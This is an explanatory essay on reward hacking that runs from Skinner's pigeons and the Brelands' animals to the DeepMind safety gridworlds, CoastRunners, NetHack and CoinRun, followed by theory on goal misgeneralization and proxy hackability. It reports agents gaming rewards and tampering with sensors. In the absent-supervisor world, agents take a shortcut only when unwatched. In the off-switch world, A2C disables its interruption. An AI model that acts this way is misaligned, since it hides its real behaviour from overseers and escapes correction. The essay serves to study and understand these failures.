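In the 1948 paper *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner describes feeding hungry, caged pigeons regardless of what they did. A clock swung a food hopper into reach at regular intervals, often every 15 seconds. Six of the eight birds developed habits clear enough for two observers to agree on how often they occurred. One bird turned anticlockwise two or three times between feedings, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads like pendulums.

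Skinner proposed that a bird tended to repeat whatever it happened to be doing when the food arrived. It was therefore often doing the same thing when food arrived again. One bird took up a sideways hop and made more than 10,000 responses after the food stopped before the habit died out. Skinner compared this to the rituals card players use to change their luck.

Superstitious behaviour of this kind is not reward hacking. Skinner did not intend the birds to follow any rule, and the food would have come just as often if a bird had done nothing instead of hopping. An animal that puts twigs in the machine, by contrast, gets peanuts it would not get by waiting.

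Skinner's observations have held up better than his explanation. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, notes that the 1948 paper omits basic details such as the number of sessions. Steele also describes a later experiment that contradicts it, in which John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag recorded what six pigeons did between timed feedings. For seven sessions, one bird spent more than 90% of the last two seconds before food with its head in the feeder. By Skinner's account, that habit should have grown stronger. Instead, the bird abruptly switched to pecking the feeder wall, which remained its main response at that moment for the next 29 sessions. The other five made similar switches. Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that hunger and the expectation of food bring out particular behaviours in pigeons, so the habits were not random acts reinforced by food that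 happened to follow them.

### Pigs that stopped earning

Animals can also drift away from a behaviour that earns them food. Keller and Marian Breland trained more than 6,000 animals, from 38 species, for shows and advertisements. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes a raccoon that was supposed to put coins in a metal box for food. With one coin, it was slow to let go. When it needed two coins to earn food, it rubbed them together for seconds or minutes and dipped them into the box without releasing them. The rubbing got worse although it earned nothing, and the Brelands gave up on the exhibit.

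Pigs trained to carry wooden coins to a large piggy bank for food did well at first. Over weeks or months, pig after pig started dropping the coins on the way, rooting at them and tossing them in the air. One pig eventually took about 10 minutes to move four coins about six feet, and no longer earned enough food for the day. Making the pigs hungrier made the problem worse.

The Brelands called this *instinctive drift*. A trained behaviour gives way to the species' natural ways of getting food, even when that delays or prevents the reward. Pigs root, and raccoons rub and wash their food. The Brelands give few counts and chose their examples "more or less at random", but they saw the problem themselves in several species.

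Instinctive drift defeats the trainer's purpose, as reward hacking does, but it also reduces the animal's own reward. An agent that switches from litter to twigs gets more reward for less work. The pigs got less food despite working harder, so a better rule for delivering food would not obviously have helped.

The Brelands' dancing chicken is closer to a borderline case of cheating. They had wanted a chicken to stand on a platform for 12 to 15 seconds, but more than half of the birds they tried scratched at it vigorously, so they exhibited a dancing chicken instead. In the exhibit, the feeder fired after the bird's weight had been on a disc for 15 seconds, so a scratching chicken earned its food in full. A chicken that stood still would have eaten just as soon, without the 10,000 or more unnecessary scratches that one bird could make in a day, so the feeding rule allowed the scratching but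 cannot explain it.

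## What happened when small simulated agents were given flawed rewards?

Records of animals rewarded with food rarely show how much food each trick got them. In a simulation, researchers can log every action and calculate, separately from the reward, how well the agent did the intended task. When they did this with small learning agents, the agents often received high rewards while doing the task badly.

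### Two scores for one agent

The most systematic of these experiments is the set of gridworlds that Leike and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2017. Each world has at most 10 × 10 cells, and an episode lasts up to 100 steps. By default, the agent loses 1 point per step. In several worlds, reaching a goal cell earns it 50 points and ends the episode.

The program computes both the visible reward and the hidden performance function R*. Leike and colleagues call a task a *robustness problem* if the two are the same and a *specification problem* if they differ.

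Fixing a failure earns the agent more reward in some problems but not in others. In one robustness problem, the researchers moved a bridge across a lava lake by one cell after training. The agents ran into the lava or kept bumping into a wall, and averaged −72.5 and −78.5 points. An agent that coped with the move would have earned more. In a specification problem, an agent that stops using the loophole earns no more and may earn less.

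There are five specification worlds:

| World | Visible reward | Hidden performance | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | Points for entering arrow tiles clockwise | Progress round the track | Both dithered instead of completing laps |
| Tomato watering | Plants that look watered | Plants that are watered | Both used the bucket |
| Absent supervisor | Reaching the goal, with a penalty for a shortcut only if a supervisor is present | The same, but the penalty always applies | Both took the shortcut when the supervisor was absent |
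| Side effects | Reaching the goal | The same, minus 5 or 10 for leaving a box stuck against a wall or in a corner | Both ignored whether the box got stuck |
| Off-switch | Reaching the goal | The same, but only for episodes without an interruption | A2C disabled the switch and Rainbow did not |

Leike and colleagues trained two learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow. A2C is a policy-gradient learner, and Rainbow is a descendant of Q-learning that estimates values with a neural network instead of a table. They trained each algorithm for a million steps per world and repeated the training 20 times with different random numbers.

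In the first four worlds, both agents earned high rewards but scored poorly on hidden performance. The researchers plotted these scores as learning curves and reported no averages. They discarded the worst quarter of the runs, mainly because A2C was unstable, and had to tune the agents considerably to get high visible rewards. The results therefore show what successful learners did, but give little evidence of how often an untuned agent would find the loophole.

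In the off-switch world, A2C and Rainbow learned different behaviour from the same reward. The agent has to cross a cell that has a 50% chance of stopping it for the rest of the episode. It can prevent this by going out of its way to press a button. A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow didn't, as long as the program recorded the forced action during an interruption as the one taken. Theory had predicted this for Q-learning, because the interruption then doesn't lower the estimated value of the action the agent tried to take.

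### What a lap of the boat race earns

In the code that Leike and colleagues released, the boat's track is a ring of eight cells in which corners and arrow tiles alternate. The boat loses 1 point with every step and gains 3 when it enters an arrow tile clockwise.

| Behaviour | Steps | Visible reward | Visible reward per step | Hidden performance per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full lap | 8 | 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
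| Two-cell loop | 2 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Over 100 steps, looping and completing laps each earn a visible reward of 50, but hidden performance is 100 for laps and 0 for looping. No other route earns more, because no two arrow tiles are adjacent and the boat can enter one at most every second step. A comment in the code acknowledges the tie. In later tests with 50-step episodes, where the maximum visible reward is 25, *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* reports about 24 for a language model that completed laps and about 22 for models that looped.

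The two behaviours earn the same reward at every step as well as on average. Starting from a corner, both earn 2, −1, 2, −1 and so on, so no discount factor could make an agent prefer one to the other.

Each time the agent stands on an arrow tile, it is free to go on to the next corner or back to the previous one. If it chose at random, it would go on half the time and average a hidden score of 50. But a trained agent of Rainbow's type usually takes whichever action has the higher estimate, so small errors in the estimates can make it choose the same direction every time it reaches a given tile. If going on and going back were equally likely to have the higher estimate at each of the four tiles, the agent would have a 1 in 16 chance of completing laps, because going on would need the higher estimate at all four. Otherwise, it would get stuck at the first tile where going back had the higher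 estimate. That may be why Rainbow went back and forth, although Leike and colleagues report no test of the cause. They note that the reward is not potential-based, a condition on shaping rewards that would rule out profitable loops.

### Worlds where the loophole earns more

The tomato garden has no such tie. Each plant has a 3% chance of drying out per step, so a plant that the agent waters every 20 steps is in a watered state about 76% of the time on average. With the bucket, the agent gets the reward it would get if the plant were watered 100% of the time. A plant that nobody waters for 100 steps has about a 5% chance of not drying out.

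The bucket changes what the agent observes, and the reward depends on that observation, so the case is close to reward tampering. Leike and colleagues cite earlier work by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who called this the *delusion box* problem and showed that any reinforcement learning agent is vulnerable to it.

The absent supervisor world has a loophole that works only when the supervisor is absent. The supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can tell which ones. In the released layout, the shortcut to the goal takes three steps and crosses a yellow tile, while the long way takes nine. The agent loses 30 points for stepping on the yellow tile if the supervisor is there.

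| Route | Reward, supervisor present | Reward, supervisor absent | Hidden performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 17 | 47 | 17 |
| Long way | 41 | 41 | 41 |

Always taking the long way earns 41 points. Taking it only under supervision earns 44 on average but lowers hidden performance from 41 to 29. Both agents learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent.

An agent that behaves like this would pass supervised tests no matter how many were run. Leike and colleagues compare the problem to the diesel cars that behaved differently during emissions tests. The agent doesn't need a concept of being watched, because the supervisor's presence is part of what it observes. It can learn separate estimates for when the supervisor is present and absent, just as it would for two different rooms.

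### A block in front of the camera

In 2015, the researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a world in which an agent could gain by blocking its supervisor's view. The writer Gwern Branwen programmed a version with help from another programmer and describes the result in *DQN agent in toy control problem*.

A robot pushes six blocks around a 5 × 7 grid with a hole in the bottom right corner. The designer wants exactly one block in the hole. A camera watches the bottom row, and when a block goes into the hole, the episode ends unless another block in that row obstructs the view. Each block in the hole has an 80% chance of earning 1 point. Armstrong had suggested 99%, but Branwen lowered it because learning was too slow.

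The robot can complete the intended task in three moves. It starts in the top right corner and pushes the block directly below it down into the hole, for an expected reward of 0.8. If the robot first leaves a different block in the bottom row, the episode continues after the first delivery, and a second delivery raises the expected reward to 1.6. The extra moves carry no direct penalty, although the episode ends after 1,000 steps and the agent discounts later rewards slightly.

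The blocks and the robot can be arranged in tens of millions of ways, too many for a table of estimates to be practical, so Branwen used a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the values with a neural network. Within 3,000 actions, the agent seemed to learn to push a block into the hole. By 30,000 actions, it seemed to have learned to push a block into the bottom row first, as the loophole requires.

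"Seemed" is Branwen's own word, and the write-up adds that it is hard to tell what the network is thinking. It does not report how many blocks went into the hole per episode, so the block in the bottom row may have been an accident. Training a second agent with a camera that blocks cannot obstruct would help check this. If the first agent was exploiting the camera, the second should gain nothing by leaving a block there. Without such a comparison, Armstrong's world clearly shows how a simple learner could exploit a camera, but it is weak evidence that this agent did so.

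### Loopholes that nobody planned

Armstrong and Leike's team put loopholes into their worlds on purpose. Other researchers came across them while trying to get something else to work.

The original boat race is the best-known case. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that played the racing game CoastRunners. The game gives no points directly for progress, but the researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the agent circled in an isolated lagoon, hitting three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored 20% higher on average than human players.

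According to OpenAI, an agent could not have scored as much in CoastRunners by completing the course normally. A learner therefore has an incentive to abandon the race in CoastRunners, whereas in the gridworld version it has no incentive either way. A small bonus for finishing would make finishing the better choice in the gridworld, but might not be enough in CoastRunners.

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm used Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, to train an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point. Part of every circle headed towards the goal, so the agent could earn the same reward on each lap. A matching penalty for riding away would have cancelled the gain.

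The robot arm that flipped a Lego brick was also simulated. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017) describes an arm with nine degrees of freedom, six in the arm and three in its fingers. The researchers trained it with an extended version of DDPG, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous movements. The full task was to reach for a brick, grasp it and stack it on another.

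Krakovna and colleagues add that the height of the red brick's bottom face counted only while the arm was not touching the brick, so holding it in the air earned nothing. If both bricks are the same size, stacking the red brick and turning it upside down both raise its bottom face by about the height of one brick, so on this description they earned about the same reward. Turning it over was much easier, so an agent exploring at random would probably discover that sooner.

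### Flawed scores and under-constrained worlds

Dharna and colleagues sort cases of reward hacking into two overlapping groups. In the first, the scoring rule is flawed, so the agent earns points for behaviour the designer did not want. In the second, the rule may be reasonable, but the world is under-constrained, so the agent can get past the challenge through a bug or an omission. Designers usually fix the first kind of problem by changing the reward and the second by changing the world.

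Dharna and colleagues count CoastRunners as a flawed scoring rule. The bicycle, the brick and the gridworld boat race also fit that category, because each agent earned points for the wrong thing through the ordinary mechanics of its world. Armstrong's world is closer to the under-constrained kind. Ending the episode after one block is a sensible rule, but nothing prevents a block from obstructing the camera that enforces it.

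A more recent case, published in 2024, comes from the game Pokémon Red. The programmer Peter Whidden wanted an agent to explore, so he rewarded it for every screen that differed enough from those it had already seen. The agent left its starting room but then stayed in a part of the first town where moving water, flowers and characters kept producing new screens. Whidden solved the problem by raising the threshold for how different a screen had to be. The peanut box would also need a stricter sensor, although the sensor in the Pokémon case measured novelty accurately, and the problem was that the agent could find new screens without exploring.

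In 2024, Klissarov and colleagues trained another agent to find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down in the dungeon game NetHack. The program recorded a success when something that looked like the Oracle appeared next to the agent. By this measure the agent succeeded 40% of the time, which no earlier method had managed, but the researchers found that it had stayed on the first level. It had killed and eaten a monster called a yellow mold, which causes hallucinations that make every monster on the screen look like a different one at each step. This case is harder to classify because the check was flawed in relying on appearance, but the world also contained a way to change appearances, much like the tomato garden with its bucket.

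Earlier algorithms had not found this loophole. Klissarov and colleagues had given their agent extra rewards for what looked like progress to a language model, and they suspected that these rewards led it to explore deeply enough to reach rarer parts of the game. If so, better exploration made the flawed check more harmful, which fits Krakovna and colleagues' warning about better algorithms.

The group a case falls into sometimes depends on how it was repaired. In a StarCraft II test from 2019, researchers wanted to train agents to win small battles, but the agents learned to run out of the area where they controlled their units. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought for them. Dharna and colleagues count this as an under-constrained world because the researchers fixed it by changing the boundary. They say they would have counted it as a flawed reward if the researchers had penalised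 the agents for leaving instead. The agents would have behaved the same way before either repair, so the grouping is more useful for deciding what to fix than for describing what an agent has learned.

### Were these worlds built to fail?

One could object that the gridworlds prove little, since the researchers designed the loopholes into them. An agent built to maximise one score will often do badly on a different score it never sees.

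Leike and colleagues accept much of this. They say the failures in the specification worlds were to be expected, because neither algorithm has any mechanism for avoiding them, and that the agents are not at fault. They say the apparent unfairness is deliberate, meant to show how a flawed reward typically affects behaviour and what can happen when an agent maximises it without restriction. They also argue that designers can face the same mismatch in real tasks, and that other kinds of agent could do better, for instance by asking people for feedback.

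The objection is right that building five worlds with flawed rewards and finding that agents exploit them doesn't show how many ordinary rewards have similar flaws. But not all the outcomes were certain in advance. In the boat race, the agents could have earned just as much reward by completing laps, and A2C and Rainbow behaved differently at the off-switch.

CoastRunners, the bicycle and the brick are better evidence that loopholes also turn up when nobody has planned them. For this reason, Dharna and colleagues mostly leave out staged demonstrations and concentrate on surprises from research with other aims. But collections like theirs can't show how often loopholes occur either, because people tend to record agents that do something strange, not agents that simply learn their task. Krakovna and colleagues had gathered around 60 examples by 2020, but without a matching count of projects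 in which the reward worked as intended.

Leike and colleagues propose a more modest use for their worlds, as minimal safety checks. An algorithm that misbehaves in a grid of a few dozen cells is unlikely to be safe in a more complicated setting. Passing is much weaker evidence of safety, because a test can miss problems. An agent might even pass the boat race by luck. If it made its four tied choices at random, it would still complete laps in about one run in 16.

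## Has the agent learned the rule, the payment or something else?

We can't tell from deposits alone what the agent has learned, just as we can't tell from completed laps alone whether a boat has learned to race or got lucky. Suppose the agent trained in the yard without twigs now deposits litter on almost every trial. It may have learned the intended rule, to put litter in the box, or it may have learned to do whatever will bring a peanut. It may also have learned to react to a cue. If the dispenser clicks at the start of each trial as it loads a peanut, the agent may be carrying its litter towards the click. In the yard, the click always comes from the box and litter nearly always brings a peanut, so all three explanations predict the same deposits.

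### Three tests on the peanut box

To tell the explanations apart, the designer has to test the agent in conditions where they predict different behaviour. The designer can jam the dispenser so that it still clicks but drops nothing, or set it to drop a free peanut at the start of each trial and none for deposits. A third option is to move the clicker to a dummy box with no bottom, so that litter put in it falls back on the ground, while the real box still delivers peanuts. In each test, the agent can see the change before it acts.

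| What the agent has learned | Jammed dispenser | Free peanuts | Moved click |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once: put litter in the box | Keeps depositing | Keeps depositing | Uses the real box |
| At once: do whatever will bring a peanut | Stops | Stops | Uses the real box |
| At once: take litter to the click | Keeps depositing | Keeps depositing | Uses the dummy box |
| At once: a Q-learner's table of estimates | Keeps depositing | Keeps depositing | Uses the real box |
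| After relearning: any of these | Stops | Stops | Uses the real box |

An agent that works out what will bring a peanut stops making deposits in the first two tests, because each deposit carries an effort penalty of 0.4 and no longer adds a peanut. Only moving the click identifies an agent that follows the sound.

The last row assumes that the agent explores and keeps learning from peanuts minus effort. Waiting is then the best action when the dispenser is jammed (0 against −0.4) and when peanuts are free (1 against 0.6), so training pushes the agent towards waiting whatever it had learned before. A designer who looks too late will see the same behaviour in every case. Switching off learning during the test preserves the differences in behaviour that come from what the agent had learned before.

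The Q-learner's table has no entry for a jam or a click. With the same settings as before, it stops depositing litter only after eight unrewarded deposits. Free peanuts take far longer to change its behaviour. With two actions and an exploration rate of 10%, the agent waits at random on one trial in 20. Its estimate for waiting passes 0.6 only after nine of these waits, which takes about 180 trials. Meanwhile, its estimate for depositing litter rises from 0.5 to 0.6, because the free peanut also arrives on trials with a deposit. Skinner suspected a similar effect in his pigeons. A designer who saw the agent deposit litter for 100 trials despite the free peanuts might conclude that it had learned the rule, when it just hadn't tried waiting often enough.

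### Tampering with the reward and pursuing the wrong goal

These tests also help to separate reward hacking from two related failures. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses the term *reward tampering* for an agent's inappropriate influence on the process that produces its reward. The agent may change the function that turns observations into reward, or the information that the function receives. In the peanut box, it could turn a screw so that each deposit releases two peanuts, or stick a wrapper over the sensor so that the box registers litter on every trial. An agent that deposits twigs does neither, because the sensor already accepted 80% of twigs before the agent tried one.

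Everitt and colleagues illustrate the first kind with a gridworld of rocks and diamonds. The designer wants diamonds in a goal area, but the reward function at first rewards rocks instead, until the agent corrects it by visiting the user's cell. Two other cells let the agent switch the reward for rocks and for diamonds between −1 and +1. A standard learner's best policy is to set both rewards to +1 and push both rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

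*Goal misgeneralization* can happen even when the reward is right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) applies the term to an agent that keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them for the wrong goal, and so earns little reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds that the agent must still be able to achieve the intended goal in those conditions. It does not require the agent to represent a goal internally or have a "desire" to pursue one.

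Suppose the peanut box's sensor is perfect and all the litter in the yard is foil wrappers. An agent that judges objects by their appearance could learn to deposit shiny things. In the park, it would then bring picnickers' teaspoons. It would still be good at finding, carrying and depositing objects, but the box gives no peanuts for spoons. Getting stuck on the kerb would be a different failure, a loss of ability.

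Shah and colleagues produced this kind of failure in a gridworld where an agent gained 1 point for collecting an apple and lost 1 for colliding with a monster, and where a shield destroyed a monster on contact. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step tests, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and picked up fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included time without monsters, did almost as well as the one trained on 200-step episodes.

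Further training affects hacking and misgeneralization differently. If the agent in the park is still learning, every rejected teaspoon lowers the value it estimates for spoons, while the peanuts it gets for twigs reinforce its twig habit. Langosco and colleagues similarly distinguish a model that exploits a flawed reward, and so scores highly on it, from one that has misgeneralized and scores poorly on the reward it trained on.

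### Where the tomato bucket belongs

In the tomato garden, the agent reward hacks by standing in a bucket that makes every plant look watered. This is also tampering with the reward function's input, which Everitt and colleagues define as the agent changing how observations relate to the facts that matter for the task, beyond the range the designer intended. In a very similar example of theirs, the agent earns reward for the diamonds it sees in the goal area, and it can add fake diamonds to its view, like taping pictures to a camera lens.

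Their introduction excludes "gaming" a reward function from reward tampering, but they later call input tampering a variety of gaming. The later wording fits the bucket better, because it allows one act to be both. The categories overlap without either containing the other:

| Behaviour | Training reward | Alters measurement or payment? | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depositing twigs | High | No | Reward hacking |
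| Covering the sensor and depositing nothing | High | Yes | Reward hacking and tampering |
| Doubling the payment and still depositing litter | High | Yes | Reward tampering |
| Bringing teaspoons to a perfect sensor | Low | No | Goal misgeneralization |
| Standing in the tomato bucket | High | Yes | Reward hacking and tampering |

The agent that doubles its payment still collects the litter, so it keeps to the rule about litter while interfering with the machine.

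Everitt and colleagues also note that an agent may have a reason not to tamper with the observations that determine its reward if it needs them to find its way. This gives little protection in the tomato garden, where the agent can stand still under the bucket and earn full reward. It gives none in the peanut box, because covering the machine's sensor doesn't affect what the agent sees.

Using the bucket is not goal misgeneralization, because the agent does it under the conditions it trained in and earns the training reward. If the bucket were moved after training, and the agent went to the bucket's old cell and stood there among drying plants, it would be doing badly even by the flawed reward. That case is harder to classify, because it would look like goal misgeneralization although the reward was wrong from the start.

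### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration of goal misgeneralization uses CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues gave it 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. They trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, using PPO, a common policy-gradient method. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places the agents could reach. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This happened consistently across ten training runs with different random seeds.

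The reward was correct throughout. The trouble was that "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward on every training level.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*. Over 50,000 test levels, their trained agent got the coin 59.13% of the time, only slightly more often than a crude program that could only move right, jump right or move down and right. That program got the coin 55.50% of the time, because many coins lie on the way. The researchers suggest that the trained agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. They also found it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. An agent they had retrained to aim for the coin, using their company's own method, got it 71.70% of the time.

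It is less clear whether the coin attracted the agents at all. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident, and their agents hit the coin somewhat more often than that.

The agent could also have learned to head for the end wall, rather than to go right. To check, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. But a PPO agent also has a *critic*, which estimates future reward and helps to train the part that chooses actions. The critic gave its highest value to the position just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no significant difference to its estimates. So the part that chooses actions had learned to favour moving right and the critic had learned to favour reaching the wall, although the reward was for getting the coin.

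Sometimes the training doesn't determine which goal is correct. In a maze experiment, the same researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, but its training rewards were consistent with seeking either yellow objects or lines.

A little variety in training can help a lot. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agents went for it far more often in the tests. But rare exceptions may not be enough. In the peanut box example, suppose the click comes from the dummy box on 1 training trial in 100. An agent that follows the click earns −0.4 instead of 0.5 on that trial, which lowers its average reward by only 0.009. If the designer stops training once the agent is within 0.01 of the best possible average, an agent that follows the click will meet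 that standard.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this. They scale returns to between 0 and 1 and assume that training may stop within ε of the best expected return. If situations that separate the true goal from a proxy goal make up at most a share ε of training, some policy that pursues the proxy goal will score well enough for training to stop there. The theorem shows that training can end with such a policy, but not how often it will.

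### "Reward is not the optimization target"

The CoinRun agent went right although only coins paid. Alex Turner has argued on more general grounds that trained agents need not pursue reward. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. The essay argues that training does not produce such agents by default:

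1. Reward changes the agent. When it arrives, training strengthens the computations that led to it, so that they are more likely to run in similar situations.
2. Those computations are mostly about the task. If a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the robot's ways of recognising rubbish and reaching for it.
3. Training strengthens thoughts about reward only if the agent was already having them and acting on them. Turner sees no more reason for an early agent to think "this will lead to reward" than to think, in a blue room, "this will lead to the wall being blue".
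4. Selecting agents for high reward also selects for whatever goes with reward. If the goal is the only red object, agents that head for red objects do just as well as agents that seek reward.
5. A capable agent that has come to pursue tidy rooms has a reason not to seize the reward button. Pressing it would train the agent to press buttons, and the rubbish would stay where it was.

Turner accepts that reward can become an agent's target, but thinks this needs a specific explanation. A note added in 2023 limits the essay to *model-free* policy-gradient methods such as PPO, in which the agent does not plan with a learned model of the world.

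CoinRun supports the fourth premise, since selecting for coins also selected for running right. Shah and colleagues describe an even more direct case, in which an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and, in training, could follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers swapped in a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent kept following it and lost more and more points, although it could observe its own past reward. An agent that pursued reward should have tried another order. Neither experiment tests the fifth premise, which is about an agent that understands the reward button and what pressing it would do.

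### When an agent could pursue reward

In the discussion below Turner's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that an agent that understands the world well will often earn more by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Training should then favour agents that choose actions by expected reward. With the peanut box in the park, for example, an agent attached to litter earns 0.5 per trial, while one that can predict rewards earns 0.7 by using twigs. Christiano thought incomplete exploration would plausibly leave an agent attached to the task only if reward matched task completion perfectly in practice.

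Steve Byrnes, another AI researcher, replied that the task and the reward might match in the first examples the agent meets, so it could become attached to either or both. He would soften Turner's claim that the agent won't try to maximize reward to say that it won't *necessarily* try. That version is easier to defend and fits CoinRun just as well.

Value-based learners are another difficulty, because Turner grants that, under the conditions of the convergence theorems, they must arrive at the policy that brings the most reward. He argues that the theorems do not apply in the real world, where an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. But they nearly fit the peanut box, where the agent can safely try all three actions any number of times. The policy-gradient learner in the park also ended up with twigs, even though Turner's essay covers methods of that kind.

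Planning agents raise the most direct objection. A planner might store the prediction that a deposit brings a peanut and combine it with the value of peanuts. When it saw the jam, it would predict no peanut and stop at once. In the same discussion, Jacob Cannell argued that an agent that can predict how reward will change it can also predict the reward itself, and will pursue it unless something else weighs against doing so. Turner agrees that AIXI, a theoretical agent that explicitly plans to maximise reward, would pursue reward, but doubts that real training leads towards anything like it. What a planner pursues depends heavily on how it scores the futures it imagines. If it uses learned estimates that give a high value to the click, it will plan its way to the dummy box.

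A learner might also come to represent reward because doing so is useful in many environments. *Physics of RL*, an online essay, points out that an agent can earn high reward without representing it, in the extreme case by memorising a table of good actions for every training environment. The essay uses a mathematical toy model to compare skills that work in one environment with a general habit of reasoning about reward. In the model, if the habit starts out rare but raises reward and carries over well to other environments, it can become more common than the specific skills once training includes enough different environments. The rarer the habit is at first, the more environments this takes. These results depend on the model's assumptions, which nobody has yet measured in real training, but *Physics of RL* also reports that reasoning about reward has emerged in practice in language models.

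More recent work examines which motives could have produced the same rewarded behaviour. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes three kinds of agent that training could favour equally: agents that seek reward or something close to it, agents that earn reward because it helps them gain influence for a long-term aim, and agents with a mix of narrower motives that together earn high reward. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that people often observe reward hacking without distinguishing the behaviour from the motive behind it. The distinction matters for a capable agent because its motive affects what it does after training. An agent that seeks reward might look for new ways to get it, while a narrow habit might have no effect outside the tasks that produced it.

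### Does a table of numbers want anything?

There is little left to dispute about the three numbers in the peanut box. After the jam, the agent makes eight more deposits and then stops. If it wanted peanuts, it should have stopped as soon as it saw the jam, and if it wanted litter in the box, it should have continued after those eight. The estimates, the learning rate and the exploration rate predict both the delay and the stop. Saying that the agent wants something adds nothing to that prediction and can make it worse.

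Langosco and colleagues offer a way to check when it is useful to describe an agent as having a goal. They compare how well the agent's path fits the pursuit of some goal with how well it fits a *device*, a fixed set of reactions to what is in front of it. In a 20 × 20 gridworld, their method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a simulated policy that always headed for the goal's old position was goal-directed. The probability was 0.0674 for a policy that wandered at random until it reached a memorised route. The first policy started from many positions and took the shortest path each time, which is hard to explain as a fixed set of reactions.

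The peanut box has only one situation, so each possible goal and each fixed reaction corresponds to one action. If both kinds of explanation start out equally likely and allow for the same amount of random behaviour, they remain equally likely however many deposits the designer records.

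## How far can a proxy reward be trusted?

A designer would not need to know what an agent has learned if raising the proxy return never lowered the true return. Researchers have worked out when this holds, and almost no proxy meets the strictest version of the condition. More proxies meet weaker versions, but the designer then has to know something about how the proxy relates to the true reward.

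### A proxy that can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two reward functions over a set of policies. The pair is *hackable* if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair over a set of policies if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ in the set raises the proxy return J₁ and lowers the true return J₂. If no such switch exists, the pair is unhackable. The peanut box has a hackable pair, because switching from always depositing litter to always depositing twigs raises the expected proxy reward per trial from 0.5 to 0.7 and lowers the true reward from 1 to 0.

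Whether two rewards are hackable depends on the rewards and the set of policies, not on what any particular agent does. An agent that never explores might deposit litter forever, but the two rewards would still be hackable.

Skalse and colleagues use a cleaning robot to show how easily a sensible-looking simplification fails. The robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its total reward is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans.

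| True reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy reward | Hackable? | Where the two disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | – |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | Attic alone, or bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | – |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom, or kitchen alone |

In the second row, the proxy gives a higher reward for cleaning only the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, although those two together are worth twice as much. In the last row, it gives a higher reward for cleaning two rooms than for cleaning the kitchen, although the kitchen is worth 3 and the other two together are worth 2.5. Roughly, a designer can leave things out of the proxy as long as their combined value doesn't exceed the value of any single thing that stays in.

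Even the first row is safe only because the robot must either always or never clean each room. Always cleaning just the kitchen earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. Suppose the robot could instead clean just the attic on a random half of days, which earns an average of 0.5 on both rewards. Switching to this would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward.

### Why chance breaks nearly every proxy

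Skalse and colleagues consider the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random. They prove that a pair of rewards is unhackable over this set only if the two rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. The result holds for any environment with finitely many states and actions.

The peanut box with a better sensor shows why. If the false acceptance rate is 50%, a twig earns 0.4, litter earns 0.5 and waiting earns 0. Always depositing litter is now best on both rewards, and no policy does worse on either than always waiting. Mixtures of these two policies therefore cover the full range of each return.

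Always depositing twigs has a proxy reward of 0.4, the same as a mixture of 80% litter and 20% waiting, but a true reward of 0, the same as always waiting. Switching to all twigs from the halfway mixture, 40% litter and 60% waiting, raises the proxy reward from 0.2 to 0.4 but lowers the true reward from 0.4 to 0. Such a reversal is impossible only if, for every policy, the mixture with the same proxy reward also has the same true reward. The two rewards then rank all policies identically.

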